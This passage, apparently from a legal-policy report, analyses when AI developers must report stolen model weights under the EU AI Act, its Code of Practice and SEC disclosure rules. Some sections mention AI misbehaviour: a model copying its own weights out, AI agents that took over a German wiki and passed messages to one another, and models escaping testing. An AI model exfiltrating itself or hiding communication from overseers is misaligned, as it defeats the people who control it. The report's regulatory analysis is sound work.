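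The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", broadly the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based. The strictest duties apply to the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three American laws. According to the European Commission's published FAQ, a provider can rebut the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

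The American state laws would therefore not cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, but the European one presumptively would. The Commission also counts the computation a developer uses to generate training data with another model, unless that data is publicly accessible. It does not count the computation used to train the other model.

### The Act's list of harms

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The article, reproduced in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, also requires the authorities to keep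 what they receive confidential. It does not require the provider to tell the public or its customers, and it places no duty on a company that only hosts the weights.

The Act defines "serious incident" in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. It means an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
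- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list is wider than the injury condition in the American laws. If a thief used a stolen model to empty thousands of bank accounts, the provider would struggle to deny that the theft had indirectly led to serious harm to property. But the theft must still have led to one of the listed harms.

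There are two ways to argue that a theft meets the definition on its own. The first is that losing the weights' secrecy is itself a harm to property. This argument is also available in California, and the same objection would apply here. The second is that the weights contain personal data, so the theft involves an infringement of data-protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. Whether weights contain personal data at all is disputed. Both arguments also require an incident "of an AI system", and a break-in at a storage server does not obviously qualify.

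The Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret it, suggest that the legislators saw model theft as a separate subject from incident reporting. One sentence of Recital 115 covers reporting, and it applies if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The recital then discusses cybersecurity and lists "model theft", accidental leaks and unauthorised releases among the dangers that providers should guard against. Article 55 also separates reporting, in point (c), from cybersecurity, in point (d). The legislators therefore had model theft in mind and required providers to guard against it, but did not expressly require them to report it.

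Article 73 uses the same definition for a separate reporting duty, but that duty rarely applies to a theft of weights. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to report to national authorities instead of the AI Office. A file of weights is a model, which becomes a system only once someone adds components such as a user interface. The European Commission (2025) therefore left Article 55 reports out of its draft guidance on Article 73.

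In any case, Article 73 does not yet matter in practice. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), an amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The announcement does not mention Article 73, but the article can hardly operate before the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

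### The five-day deadline in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is the only European text that sets a deadline for reporting stolen weights. Independent experts drafted it at the Commission's invitation, and providers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. In a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs wrote that they had assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers.

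Under Commitment 9 of that chapter, the deadline for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to:

| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

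Signatories therefore have half as long to report a theft as to report a death. The Code does not explain the difference, but one possible reason is that the authorities may still be able to do something about a theft.

The five days start when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The signatory does not have to be certain about the cause, because the rule also applies if it suspects the link "with reasonable likelihood". An alert about an intruder somewhere on the company's network would probably not start the period, but evidence that the intruder had reached the weights probably would. The Code permits later reports "in exceptional circumstances" but does not define them.

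The Code's glossary defines exfiltration broadly, as "access or transfer" of a model's weights or associated assets from their secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. A provider that can prove access but not copying would therefore still have to report. The definition also covers a model that copies itself out, whether or not it deceived anybody.

Other cases are less certain. A dishonest employee with a valid login might not count as an "unauthorised actor", although the glossary's separate definition of insider threats includes disgruntled staff and industrial spies. If a thief copies the weights from a machine that is running the model for customers, the provider could argue that the machine was not "secure storage". Distillation is not exfiltration in this sense because it takes only the model's answers.

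The first report must contain seven kinds of information, as far as the signatory knows them:

1. the start and end dates of the incident, at least approximately;
2. the resulting harm and the people it affected;
3. the chain of events that led to the incident;
4. the model involved;
5. a description of the available material on the model's involvement;
6. what the signatory has done or intends to do in response;
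7. anything it recommends that the authorities do.

If the signatory does not yet know something on the list, it must note that in the report. The report must contain much more than California's "short and plain statement". The AI Office would learn which model the thief had taken and, from the chain of events, probably how. The recommendations could also be useful after a theft, since the provider knows better than any regulator what the stolen model can do.

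While the incident remains unresolved, the signatory must send an updated report at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved, adding an analysis of the root cause and any connected patterns, such as earlier near misses. The signatory must keep its records for at least five years from the date of the record or of the incident, whichever is later.

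It is unclear when a theft of weights counts as resolved. The glossary requires corrective measures "to rectify the harm, if possible," and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The words "if possible" seem to let a provider close the matter once it has repaired the weakness and done what it can about the risk, even though it cannot recall the stolen file. On a stricter reading, the risk continues for as long as somebody can run the copy, so the four-weekly reports might continue for years.

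The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents by reviewing sources such as police reports, news coverage and social media, and to make it easier for users and other outsiders to report incidents to them. A signatory that had reported a theft would therefore have some obligation to look for signs that the stolen copy was later used in a crime. California's law places no equivalent duty on a developer that has lost a model.

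On November 4, 2025, the Commission published a reporting template whose fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). Providers can use it to help show compliance with Article 55(1)(c). The law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which suggests the template lacks one.

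Under both the template and the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This matters because Article 55(1)(d) requires an adequate level of cybersecurity, and a report of stolen weights is some evidence that the provider's security was inadequate. act legal compares the principle to the GDPR, under which notifying a data breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

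### Does a theft without victims count?

The European Commission considers that the theft must be reported under Article 55(1)(c), which it reads as covering serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure, including the exfiltration of its parameters (another word for weights). It cites the "possible implications" of such breaches for two other duties in the same article, to mitigate systemic risks and to maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission seems to reason that a theft changes the risk a model poses and may expose a security failure, so the AI Office cannot supervise either duty if it never hears of the theft.

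The article's purpose supports this reading, and so does one feature of the wording. Article 3(49) defines incidents of an AI *system*, while Article 55 is about *models*, so the definition needs some adaptation to apply to Article 55.

But the adaptation needn't go as far as the Commission takes it. The obvious step is to read "model" in place of "system" and leave the list of harms alone, as the Commission does for every other kind of incident. Its answer defines a serious incident, "apart from" cybersecurity breaches, as one that leads to a harm listed in Article 3(49). The Commission has therefore added exfiltration to the list, and it has no general power to add to a definition by answering a question on a website. Only the EU's courts can interpret the Act with binding effect. A provider facing a fine could also argue that a penalty needs a clear basis in the legislation.

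For a provider that has signed the Code, the argument has a further layer. Anyone who wants to read the five-day rule narrowly can point to the following parts of the text:

- Commitment 9 concerns "serious incidents", and under the glossary the Act's definition prevails over any competing reading of a term that the Act defines.
- The rule applies if the model's involvement "led to" a breach, whereas in an ordinary theft the model is the thing stolen and not the cause.
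- The first report must state the resulting harm and the victim, which presupposes that there is one.
- The glossary defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have materialised but did not. A theft that has hurt nobody fits this description fairly well, and signatories report near misses only as background to a serious incident.

On this reading, the five-day rule only shortens the deadline for reporting a theft that has already caused one of the listed harms. That is possible, but it would give the rule little effect. The provider would usually learn of the theft well before it learned of any harm, and by then a five-day deadline would no longer serve its purpose. It is also hard to see why the drafters would have defined exfiltration to include mere access to the weights if they cared only about thefts that had already caused harm.

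The Code's rules of interpretation also support the wider reading. Signatories accept that its terms should serve the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, and that the chapter should be read in accordance with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. The Commission's published answer is at least close to such guidance. A signatory that did not report a theft would therefore already have accepted much of the Commission's argument against it.

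Signing the Code does not make it law, however. act legal describes Commitment 9 as a set of binding obligations, but the same commentary calls the Code a voluntary tool. To fine a provider for not reporting the theft, the Commission would have to show that the silence infringed Article 55 of the Act. The Code would matter mainly as evidence. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but a provider that ignores the Code's reporting rule can hardly use the Code to show that it met its reporting duty. Even for a provider that follows the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the text published by the European Commission (2025).

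### Signatories and non-signatories

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the five-day rule. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The Code remains open to new signatories.

A provider that has not signed the Code of Practice is still bound by Article 55 but has no fixed reporting deadline. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay" and demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission assesses. The Commission says the provider must explain why its means are adequate, and that it expects proactive reporting from both signatories and non-signatories.

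If someone stole the weights of an unreleased version of a Meta model that had systemic risk and was on the EU market, Meta would have two defences that a signatory of the Code lacks. It could argue that Article 55 does not cover a theft without victims, without having to reconcile that reading with the Code. If it did report, it could argue that a report made after, say, two weeks was quick enough in the circumstances. The Commission would probably still judge the delay against the Code's five days, since it has accepted the Code as an adequate way to comply, but it would have to justify applying that standard to a company that never agreed to it.

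### Models that are not on the market

Some of the most valuable weights belong to models that the public has never used. Developers train models months before release, keep some for internal research and abandon others. The Act's duties apply to providers, and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the EU market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A developer could therefore argue that it has no duty to report the theft of a model it used only for research and never intended to sell, because it is not a provider of that model and the Act does not count it as a general-purpose model.

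Three parts of the European Commission's guidance make the gap smaller than it looks. Under the first, using a model internally counts as placing it on the market at least if the use is essential for providing a product or service to third parties in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there. An unreleased model that checks every request to a public chatbot might well be essential to that service. A model that helps engineers write code for the next chatbot is a harder case, because the company could usually do the work more slowly without it.

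The Commission also treats all versions a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model. If the provider has released one of those versions, an unreleased version without safety training is arguably on the market too, as part of the same model. This probably brings many of the checkpoints a thief would most want within the Act's scope.

Some of the Act's duties begin before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10^25 operations, or after learning that it will. Recital 114 expects providers to evaluate models before first placing them on the market, and signatories of the Code promise to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". These provisions make most sense for a model that the developer intends to release. If someone steals such a model a month before its European release, the case for reporting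 is fairly strong. The case is much weaker if the developer later cancels the release, and nobody may know at the time of the theft whether that will happen.

Commentators disagree about how far the Act covers models that companies keep in-house. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes the requirement that a model be placed on the market as a gap in Article 55. Its example is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI attributed mainly to an internal research model it had never released.

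Treating versions as one model can also delay the reporting duty for new releases of older models. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Because later versions from the same initial training run count as the same model, the European Commission accepts that this grace period may cover a current release. A company could sell a model under a new name in 2026, have its weights stolen that winter, and not have to report the theft under Article 55 because the initial training run dated from early 2025. Outsiders usually cannot tell which releases the grace period covers.

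### The reports and non-reports of 2026

No public case shows how the AI Office would treat a theft of weights, but OpenAI's dealings with the office in 2026 give some idea of how providers handle incidents without obvious victims.

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion publicly and also told the AI Office about it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required a report of that incident but may not require reports of future ones. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog" (The Next Web, *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*). His complaint is consistent with OpenAI having told the AI Office, because Article 55 requires a report to that office and not to Parliament.

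The German wiki case began in the spring of 2026, when agents built by OpenAI took over a dormant German-language wiki. Over two months, they made roughly 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5 and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the models had behaved in ways nobody intended. According to The Next Web, Reuters had already established that OpenAI's leadership knew of the incident weeks before the company said anything.

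OpenAI later filed an incident report with the Commission. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed this but would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether it came "without undue delay". He said that "incident reports are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they intend to take.

OpenAI's report is relevant to theft because the company filed it even though the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown any measurable harm. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which obligation the report was meant to meet. OpenAI may have regarded the takeover of the wiki as a cyberattack under the Code, or it may have thought it prudent to file once the story was public. The case shows that a signatory will sometimes report without a listed harm, but it is weak evidence that the law requires this. It is an even weaker guide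 to theft, because outside researchers knew about this incident and may not know when a company's weights have been stolen.

In another case, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of a security incident called "RubyGems" and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow the Act, but acknowledges that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. That uncertainty could give a provider some reason to think it need not report a theft that has drawn little attention.

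### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information and documents, get access to models, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini.

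The percentage becomes the higher figure once a company's turnover exceeds €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for a first violation in any of the three American states. An actual fine for late or missing notice would probably be far lower. In setting the amount, the Commission must take account of the gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the provider made in a code of practice.

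Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July 2026, the Commission may ask for access to a model's weights and source code, and to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may order urgent interim measures, including a ban on making a model available, before it opens formal proceedings. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

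These powers are better suited to investigating a theft than to containing one. An inspection of the hosting infrastructure could show how the thief got in and whether the provider's security was adequate. But a recall or a ban affects only the provider's own copies, so it might deprive the provider's customers of the model while the thief went on using it.

Enforcement also depends on the Commission finding out about the theft. In mid-2026 the AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff, according to The Next Web. When enforcement began, the AI Office opened a secure channel for people who work with model providers to report violations, and it promises them confidentiality. An employee could use it to report a concealed theft, and the Commission may be more likely to learn of one this way than through the unit's own staff.

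The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

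In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that the AI Office had sent requests on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's hacking incidents after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that the investigation raises the question whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

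Some of the questions concern theft directly. According to the compliance firm Nemko Digital, which also relies on a press report, the Commission wants evidence of the measures laboratories take to prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and is asking about the protection of the models' physical infrastructure.

Such a request from the AI Office can bring a theft to light even if Article 55(1)(c) does not require a report. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers is "finable on its own". If the AI Office asked a provider whether anyone had ever taken its weights, the provider would have to disclose a theft or risk a fine, whether or not the theft counted as a "serious incident". However, the questions described in public are about safeguards. A provider could answer those accurately,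 and even describe security measures it had replaced since the theft, without mentioning the theft unless the AI Office asked why it had replaced them.

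## When must a company tell its investors?

A company that files reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose a theft of weights within four business days of deciding that the theft is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The duty applies even if nobody has been injured, and the disclosure is public, unlike a report to the EU's AI Office. Because the rule exists to protect investors, materiality depends on how the theft affects the company, not on how dangerous the stolen model may be to other people. A developer whose whole business is its models would probably have to disclose a theft, while a conglomerate might not. Private companies have no equivalent duty.

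### Which developers the rule covers

The rule applies to "registrants", the companies that must file regular reports with the SEC. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have been registrants for years, and two more frontier developers became registrants in 2026. SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI in February, went public in June. Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

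OpenAI still appears to be private. It announced on June 8, 2026 that it had sent the SEC confidential paperwork for a share sale, but added that "it may be a while" before it went ahead (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). A private company can also become a registrant without a listing once its shares have 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not "accredited" (broadly, wealthy or professional) investors. The count excludes most employees who received their shares as pay.

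Most foreign companies with shares listed in the United States, such as Alibaba, have a weaker duty to disclose. They report to American investors on Form 6-K, which covers what they have already published or had to publish elsewhere. If the law in their home country does not require them to disclose a theft, Form 6-K usually doesn't either.

A public company that hosts a private developer's models may still have to disclose a theft of their weights. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI models in its Azure cloud. If someone copied OpenAI's weights out of Azure, OpenAI would have nothing to file because it is private, but Microsoft would have to consider whether the break-in was material to its own business. Customers' doubts about Azure's security might matter more to Microsoft's investors than the theft of the weights.

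### Before a listing

A company that has applied to sell shares does not have to report events such as thefts under the four-day rule until its registration takes effect. When Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed its registration statement, which describes the company to future shareholders, it said that the statement had not "become effective" and that nobody could buy the shares until it did. Its November 2 filing of third-quarter results also came before the listing.

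A company preparing to sell shares to the public may also have to disclose a theft. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, it is liable to investors if its registration statement misstated a material fact when it took effect, or omitted one that it needed to include. Investors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A developer that discovered a material theft two weeks before its share sale would therefore have to amend the registration statement to disclose it or postpone the sale.

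The most likely mistake in a registration statement is to warn that attackers *could* steal the company's models when they already have. An AI developer would normally include such a warning among its "risk factors", but after a theft it would mislead investors. Alphabet faced a similar claim over its regular reports. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed the private data of Google+ users and kept quiet about it, while Alphabet told investors in its quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let the shareholders' claims go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

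A company can more easily stay silent about a theft while its draft registration statement is confidential. The public cannot read the draft until the company files it publicly, which it must do at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. According to O'Brien, Anthropic disclosed on June 1 that it was moving toward a share sale, almost five months before its public filing. If a theft had occurred in those months and Anthropic had added it to the draft, SEC staff could have read about it there, but ordinary investors could not.

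Private companies have a stronger duty not to mislead their investors than to inform them. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud, covers private shares as well as listed ones, and in 2018 the SEC brought fraud charges against Theranos, a private blood-testing company that had raised more than $700 million. The rule forbids false statements and half-truths but usually permits silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that a "pure omission" does not break the part of the rule that deals with misleading statements.

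If someone stole OpenAI's weights, the company could probably keep the theft from its existing shareholders without committing fraud. It could not safely raise new money while assuring investors that its models were secure, and employees who knew of the theft and sold shares to outsiders would risk claims of insider trading. Large investors often negotiate for more than the law gives them, such as a written promise that the company has suffered no serious breach. The company owes those promises only to the investors who negotiated them.

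### How Item 1.05 works

Companies that report to the SEC use Form 8-K to announce events too important to wait for the next quarterly report. The SEC added Item 1.05, which covers material cybersecurity incidents, in July 2023, and most companies have had to comply since December 18 of that year.

The company must first decide whether it has had a "cybersecurity incident." The federal regulation *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity* (eCFR) defines one as "an unauthorized occurrence" on or through the company's information systems that "jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of the systems or any information in them. The theft of model weights easily meets this definition because it gives an outsider confidential information from those systems.

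The definition also covers most of the awkward cases. "Occurrence" is broader than "access", so it includes an employee taking a file they were only allowed to open. No human intruder is needed, so a model copying itself out would count. Because the definition uses the word "jeopardizes", it applies to an intruder who reached the weights whether or not they finished copying them. It also covers systems that the company uses but does not own, such as rented cloud servers.

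Distillation is harder to place. It is arguably an unauthorised occurrence, but the weights stay secret throughout.

After discovering an incident, the company must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether it is material. It may not put off reporting just because an investigation is still running, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure*. When the SEC adopted the rule, it gave the example of an intruder who has reached or taken what a company regards as its "crown jewels". The company may then know enough to judge materiality, although much is still unclear. This example suits model weights well. The SEC also wrote that a board committee would be delaying unreasonably if it deliberately met later than it normally could.

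The four business days start only when the company concludes that the theft is material. If a developer discovers a theft on Monday, March 1, 2027, and concludes on Thursday, March 11 that it is material, its filing is due on Wednesday, March 17, sixteen days after the discovery. If the lawyers and engineers reasonably needed until the end of March to reach the same conclusion, the filing would be due in April. The rule sets no outer limit on the time to decide, so a company that wants more time will argue that it reasonably needed longer to reach its conclusion.

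A company may pay a ransom and get its data back before it has decided whether the attack was material. SEC staff said in June 2024 that the company must still make that decision and, if the attack was material, file a report (Arnold & Porter, *SEC Staff Issues New Cybersecurity Interpretations*, 2024). The same reasoning should apply to stolen weights, where a thief's promise to delete the copy is even less reassuring because nobody can check it. The staff also expect companies to consider whether several small attacks were related and, if so, whether they were material together, which would matter if someone took a large model in pieces over several months.

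The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact on the company, including on its finances (Morrison Foerster's *SEC Adopts Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules for Public Companies*). The company may leave out technical details that would impede its response, such as the weakness the thief used. It would be much harder to leave out the theft of the model, since the theft is what makes the incident material.

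One company has paid a penalty for being vague about what was stolen. Mimecast, an email security firm, was a victim of the Russian espionage campaign that spread through SolarWinds software, and it disclosed that the intruders had downloaded some source code. In October 2024 it paid $990,000 to settle the SEC's charge that it had played down the attack, partly by not disclosing what kind of code they had taken. Mimecast made its disclosures in 2021, before Item 1.05 of Form 8-K existed, so the SEC relied on older rules against misleading statements. A company that announced that an intruder had copied "certain proprietary files", when the files were a frontier model, would risk the same charge.

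A company that lacks some of the required information must say so in its first filing, then amend the filing within four business days of determining the missing information. After a theft of weights, the first filing might describe the intrusion, and an amendment might describe the effect on revenue. SEC staff may follow up on an incomplete filing. The clothing company V.F. Corporation reported an attack on December 15, 2023, and by January 5 it had received a staff letter citing its statement that the full scope, nature and impact were not yet known (Debevoise's *Lessons Learned One Year of Form 8-K Material* (2025)).

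The penalty for missing the deadline is fairly mild. The SEC can bring a case, but a late or missing Item 1.05 report is not by itself fraud under Rule 10b-5, and the company keeps its right to use the SEC's short form for selling new shares. The larger danger is a shareholder suit over misleading statements the company made while it had not disclosed the theft.

### Voluntary disclosure under Item 8.01

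Companies may use Item 8.01 of the same form, "Other Events", to report anything they think investors would like to know. No event requires a company to file under this item, and there is no deadline. A developer could use it to announce a theft on the first day, before knowing whether the theft is material, or to announce a theft it has judged immaterial.

In the first months of the new rule, many companies filed early under Item 1.05 and either hedged about whether the incident was material or said it was not, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*. On May 21, 2024, Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, encouraged companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material and to report others elsewhere, for example under Item 8.01 (Mondaq's *SEC Encourages Public Companies to Disclose Immaterial Cybersecurity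 Incidents Under Item 8.01*).

Using Item 8.01 for voluntary disclosures and Item 1.05 for material incidents makes the two headings more informative, but a company that has filed under Item 8.01 must still file under Item 1.05 if it later concludes that the incident was material. If a developer announced a theft voluntarily and concluded two weeks later that it was material, it would have four business days from that conclusion to file again under Item 1.05 and describe the theft's impact.

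### Is a stolen model material?

The Supreme Court set the test for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, or would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. For uncertain events, the Court added in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on the event's probability and magnitude, in light of all the company's activity. The product *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of a loss and *L* is its size, gives a rough first estimate of how much weight the loss deserves.

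Suppose a model brings in $8 billion a year, and its theft has a one in ten chance of costing the owner a quarter of that. The possible loss is $2 billion and the expected loss is $200 million. These are 0.5 percent and 0.05 percent of revenue for a conglomerate with revenue of $400 billion, but 20 percent and 2 percent for a developer with revenue of $10 billion. A lawyer could therefore be fairly comfortable advising the conglomerate not to tell investors about the theft, but could not comfortably give the developer the same advice.

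Courts consider qualitative factors as well as numbers when they decide whether a fact is material. When the SEC adopted Item 1.05, it listed harm to a company's reputation, customer relationships or competitiveness as possible material impacts, along with possible lawsuits or regulatory investigations.

For a conglomerate, these other effects could outweigh the lost revenue. Many Alphabet and Microsoft shareholders own the stock partly because they expect AI to supply future growth, so the flagship model probably matters more to their decisions than its contribution to this year's accounts suggests. How the thief got in could also matter. If the thief exploited a weakness in a cloud platform that also serves banks and hospitals, that weakness is a bigger concern than the stolen weights. The conglomerate has a decent argument that investors would care little if a single researcher took one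 of its several models. SpaceX, which has rocket and satellite businesses as well as AI, falls somewhere between a conglomerate and a pure AI developer.

Anthropic sells little besides access to its models and products built on them. According to Anthropic, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, more than twelve times that of a year before. People who buy shares in a company growing that fast are paying mostly for future earnings, and so for its chance of staying ahead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the registration statement as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If so, a rival with the stolen weights would get a research tool as well as a product.

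How much exclusivity the developer loses depends mainly on who has the copy. An intelligence service might use the model in secret without taking any customers from the developer. A foreign competitor could study it and avoid a good deal of research. Publication would do the most commercial damage, since anyone with enough chips could then run the model without paying, although large companies in countries that enforce trade-secret law would hesitate to use it. A developer seldom knows in the first week which of these it faces, and *Basic* requires it to weigh the bad outcomes by their likelihood before they happen.

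Reputation is probably a more dependable source of loss. Business customers send a developer their contracts, code and medical records, and the theft of its most valuable file gives them reason to ask how well it protects their data. The regulatory risk is easier to quantify. The EU AI Act's maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would be material to almost any company, though a fine near the maximum is unlikely. Litigation seems the weakest of the four at first, because customers have lost nothing and shareholders have little to sue over unless the price falls after a misleading statement. It would become serious if someone used the stolen model to hurt people.

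Companies will argue that a theft is not material, and the argument is stronger than it sounds. The developer still has the weights, the service runs as before and no customer has cancelled. Customers pay for fast, reliable access, support and an enforceable contract, none of which a thief can offer. The cost of chips and the arrival of newer models limit the copy's value. Rivals already learn a good deal from the model by distillation, so the developer had lost some of its exclusivity before the theft. Investors also had fair warning, since AI developers list theft among their risks.

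Much of this argument is right about next quarter's revenue, but materiality depends on more than that. Investors who value a developer for its lead would want to know that the lead may have shrunk, even if they then decided that it had not shrunk much. They learn little about an actual theft from a general warning that one could occur. Because models become obsolete, a thief would choose the most recent one, which may not have been released to customers at all. The argument for immateriality is strongest when the stolen model is old or the company is a conglomerate. If a company depends on its models and has just had the newest one stolen, the theft would be immaterial only in unusual circumstances.

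### What companies did about stolen source code

No registrant appears to have reported a theft of frontier weights, so the nearest precedents involve stolen source code. Like weights, source code is secret, valuable and easy to copy, and its owner can still use it after a theft.

On January 12, 2024, Microsoft detected that hackers it identified as Midnight Blizzard, a group working for the Russian state, had been reading the email of some senior executives and security staff since late November. It filed under Item 1.05 on January 19, the fourth business day after the discovery. On March 8 it amended the filing to report that the group had used information from the emails to access, or try to access, some of its source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft stated in both filings that the incident had not materially affected its operations, and it did not conclude in either that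 a material effect on its finances was likely.

Microsoft's filings are poor evidence that a conglomerate *must* disclose stolen code, though they were prompt and are often held up as a model for that reason. Microsoft never determined that the incident was material, and after Gerding's statement a company in its position would be more likely to file under Item 8.01, which is optional. On the same facts today, Microsoft could perhaps lawfully wait until its next quarterly report to disclose the incident, or leave it out of that report too.

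The case of F5, a much smaller company, supports the opposite conclusion. Its BIG-IP equipment and software manage and protect network traffic for large companies and governments. On October 15, 2025, F5 reported under Item 1.05 that a nation-state attacker had kept long-term access to some of its systems and had downloaded files, including parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed or made public. Like Microsoft, F5 stated that the incident had not materially affected its operations. It was still evaluating the effect on its finances.

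F5's shares lost roughly a tenth of their value the next day, before the evaluation was complete. Later that month, the company forecast growth of 0 to 4 percent for its new financial year, down from about 10 percent the year before. It attributed part of the slowdown to customers it expected to delay purchases because of the breach. So a theft that causes no disruption or financial loss on the day it is discovered can still be important to investors.

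The comparison with weights is imperfect. F5's customers had a particular reason to hesitate, because the stolen information could help an attacker break into their own networks. Stolen weights do not expose the developer's customers in that way. But weights are most of the developer's product, while a competitor would need much more than a network device's source code to offer a rival product. A theft of weights would probably hurt a developer less through its customers' fears and more through competition.

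### The national-security delay

F5 learned of the intruder on August 9, 2025 and told the public 67 days later. Item 1.05 lets a company postpone its filing if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would put national security or public safety at substantial risk, and tells the SEC so in writing. The Justice Department made that determination for F5 on September 12.

The first delay lasts up to 30 days from the date on which the filing was otherwise due. The Attorney General can add up to 30 more days and then, in extraordinary circumstances and solely on national-security grounds, a final 60. After those 120 days, only an SEC order can extend the delay. F5's dates would fit a single 30-day delay from a filing due on September 15. If that is what happened, F5 decided that the theft was material around September 9, a month after discovering it. The company's assessment and the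 government's delay would then each have taken about a month, so the "unreasonable delay" standard may allow a month of assessment even when the stolen code is obviously important.

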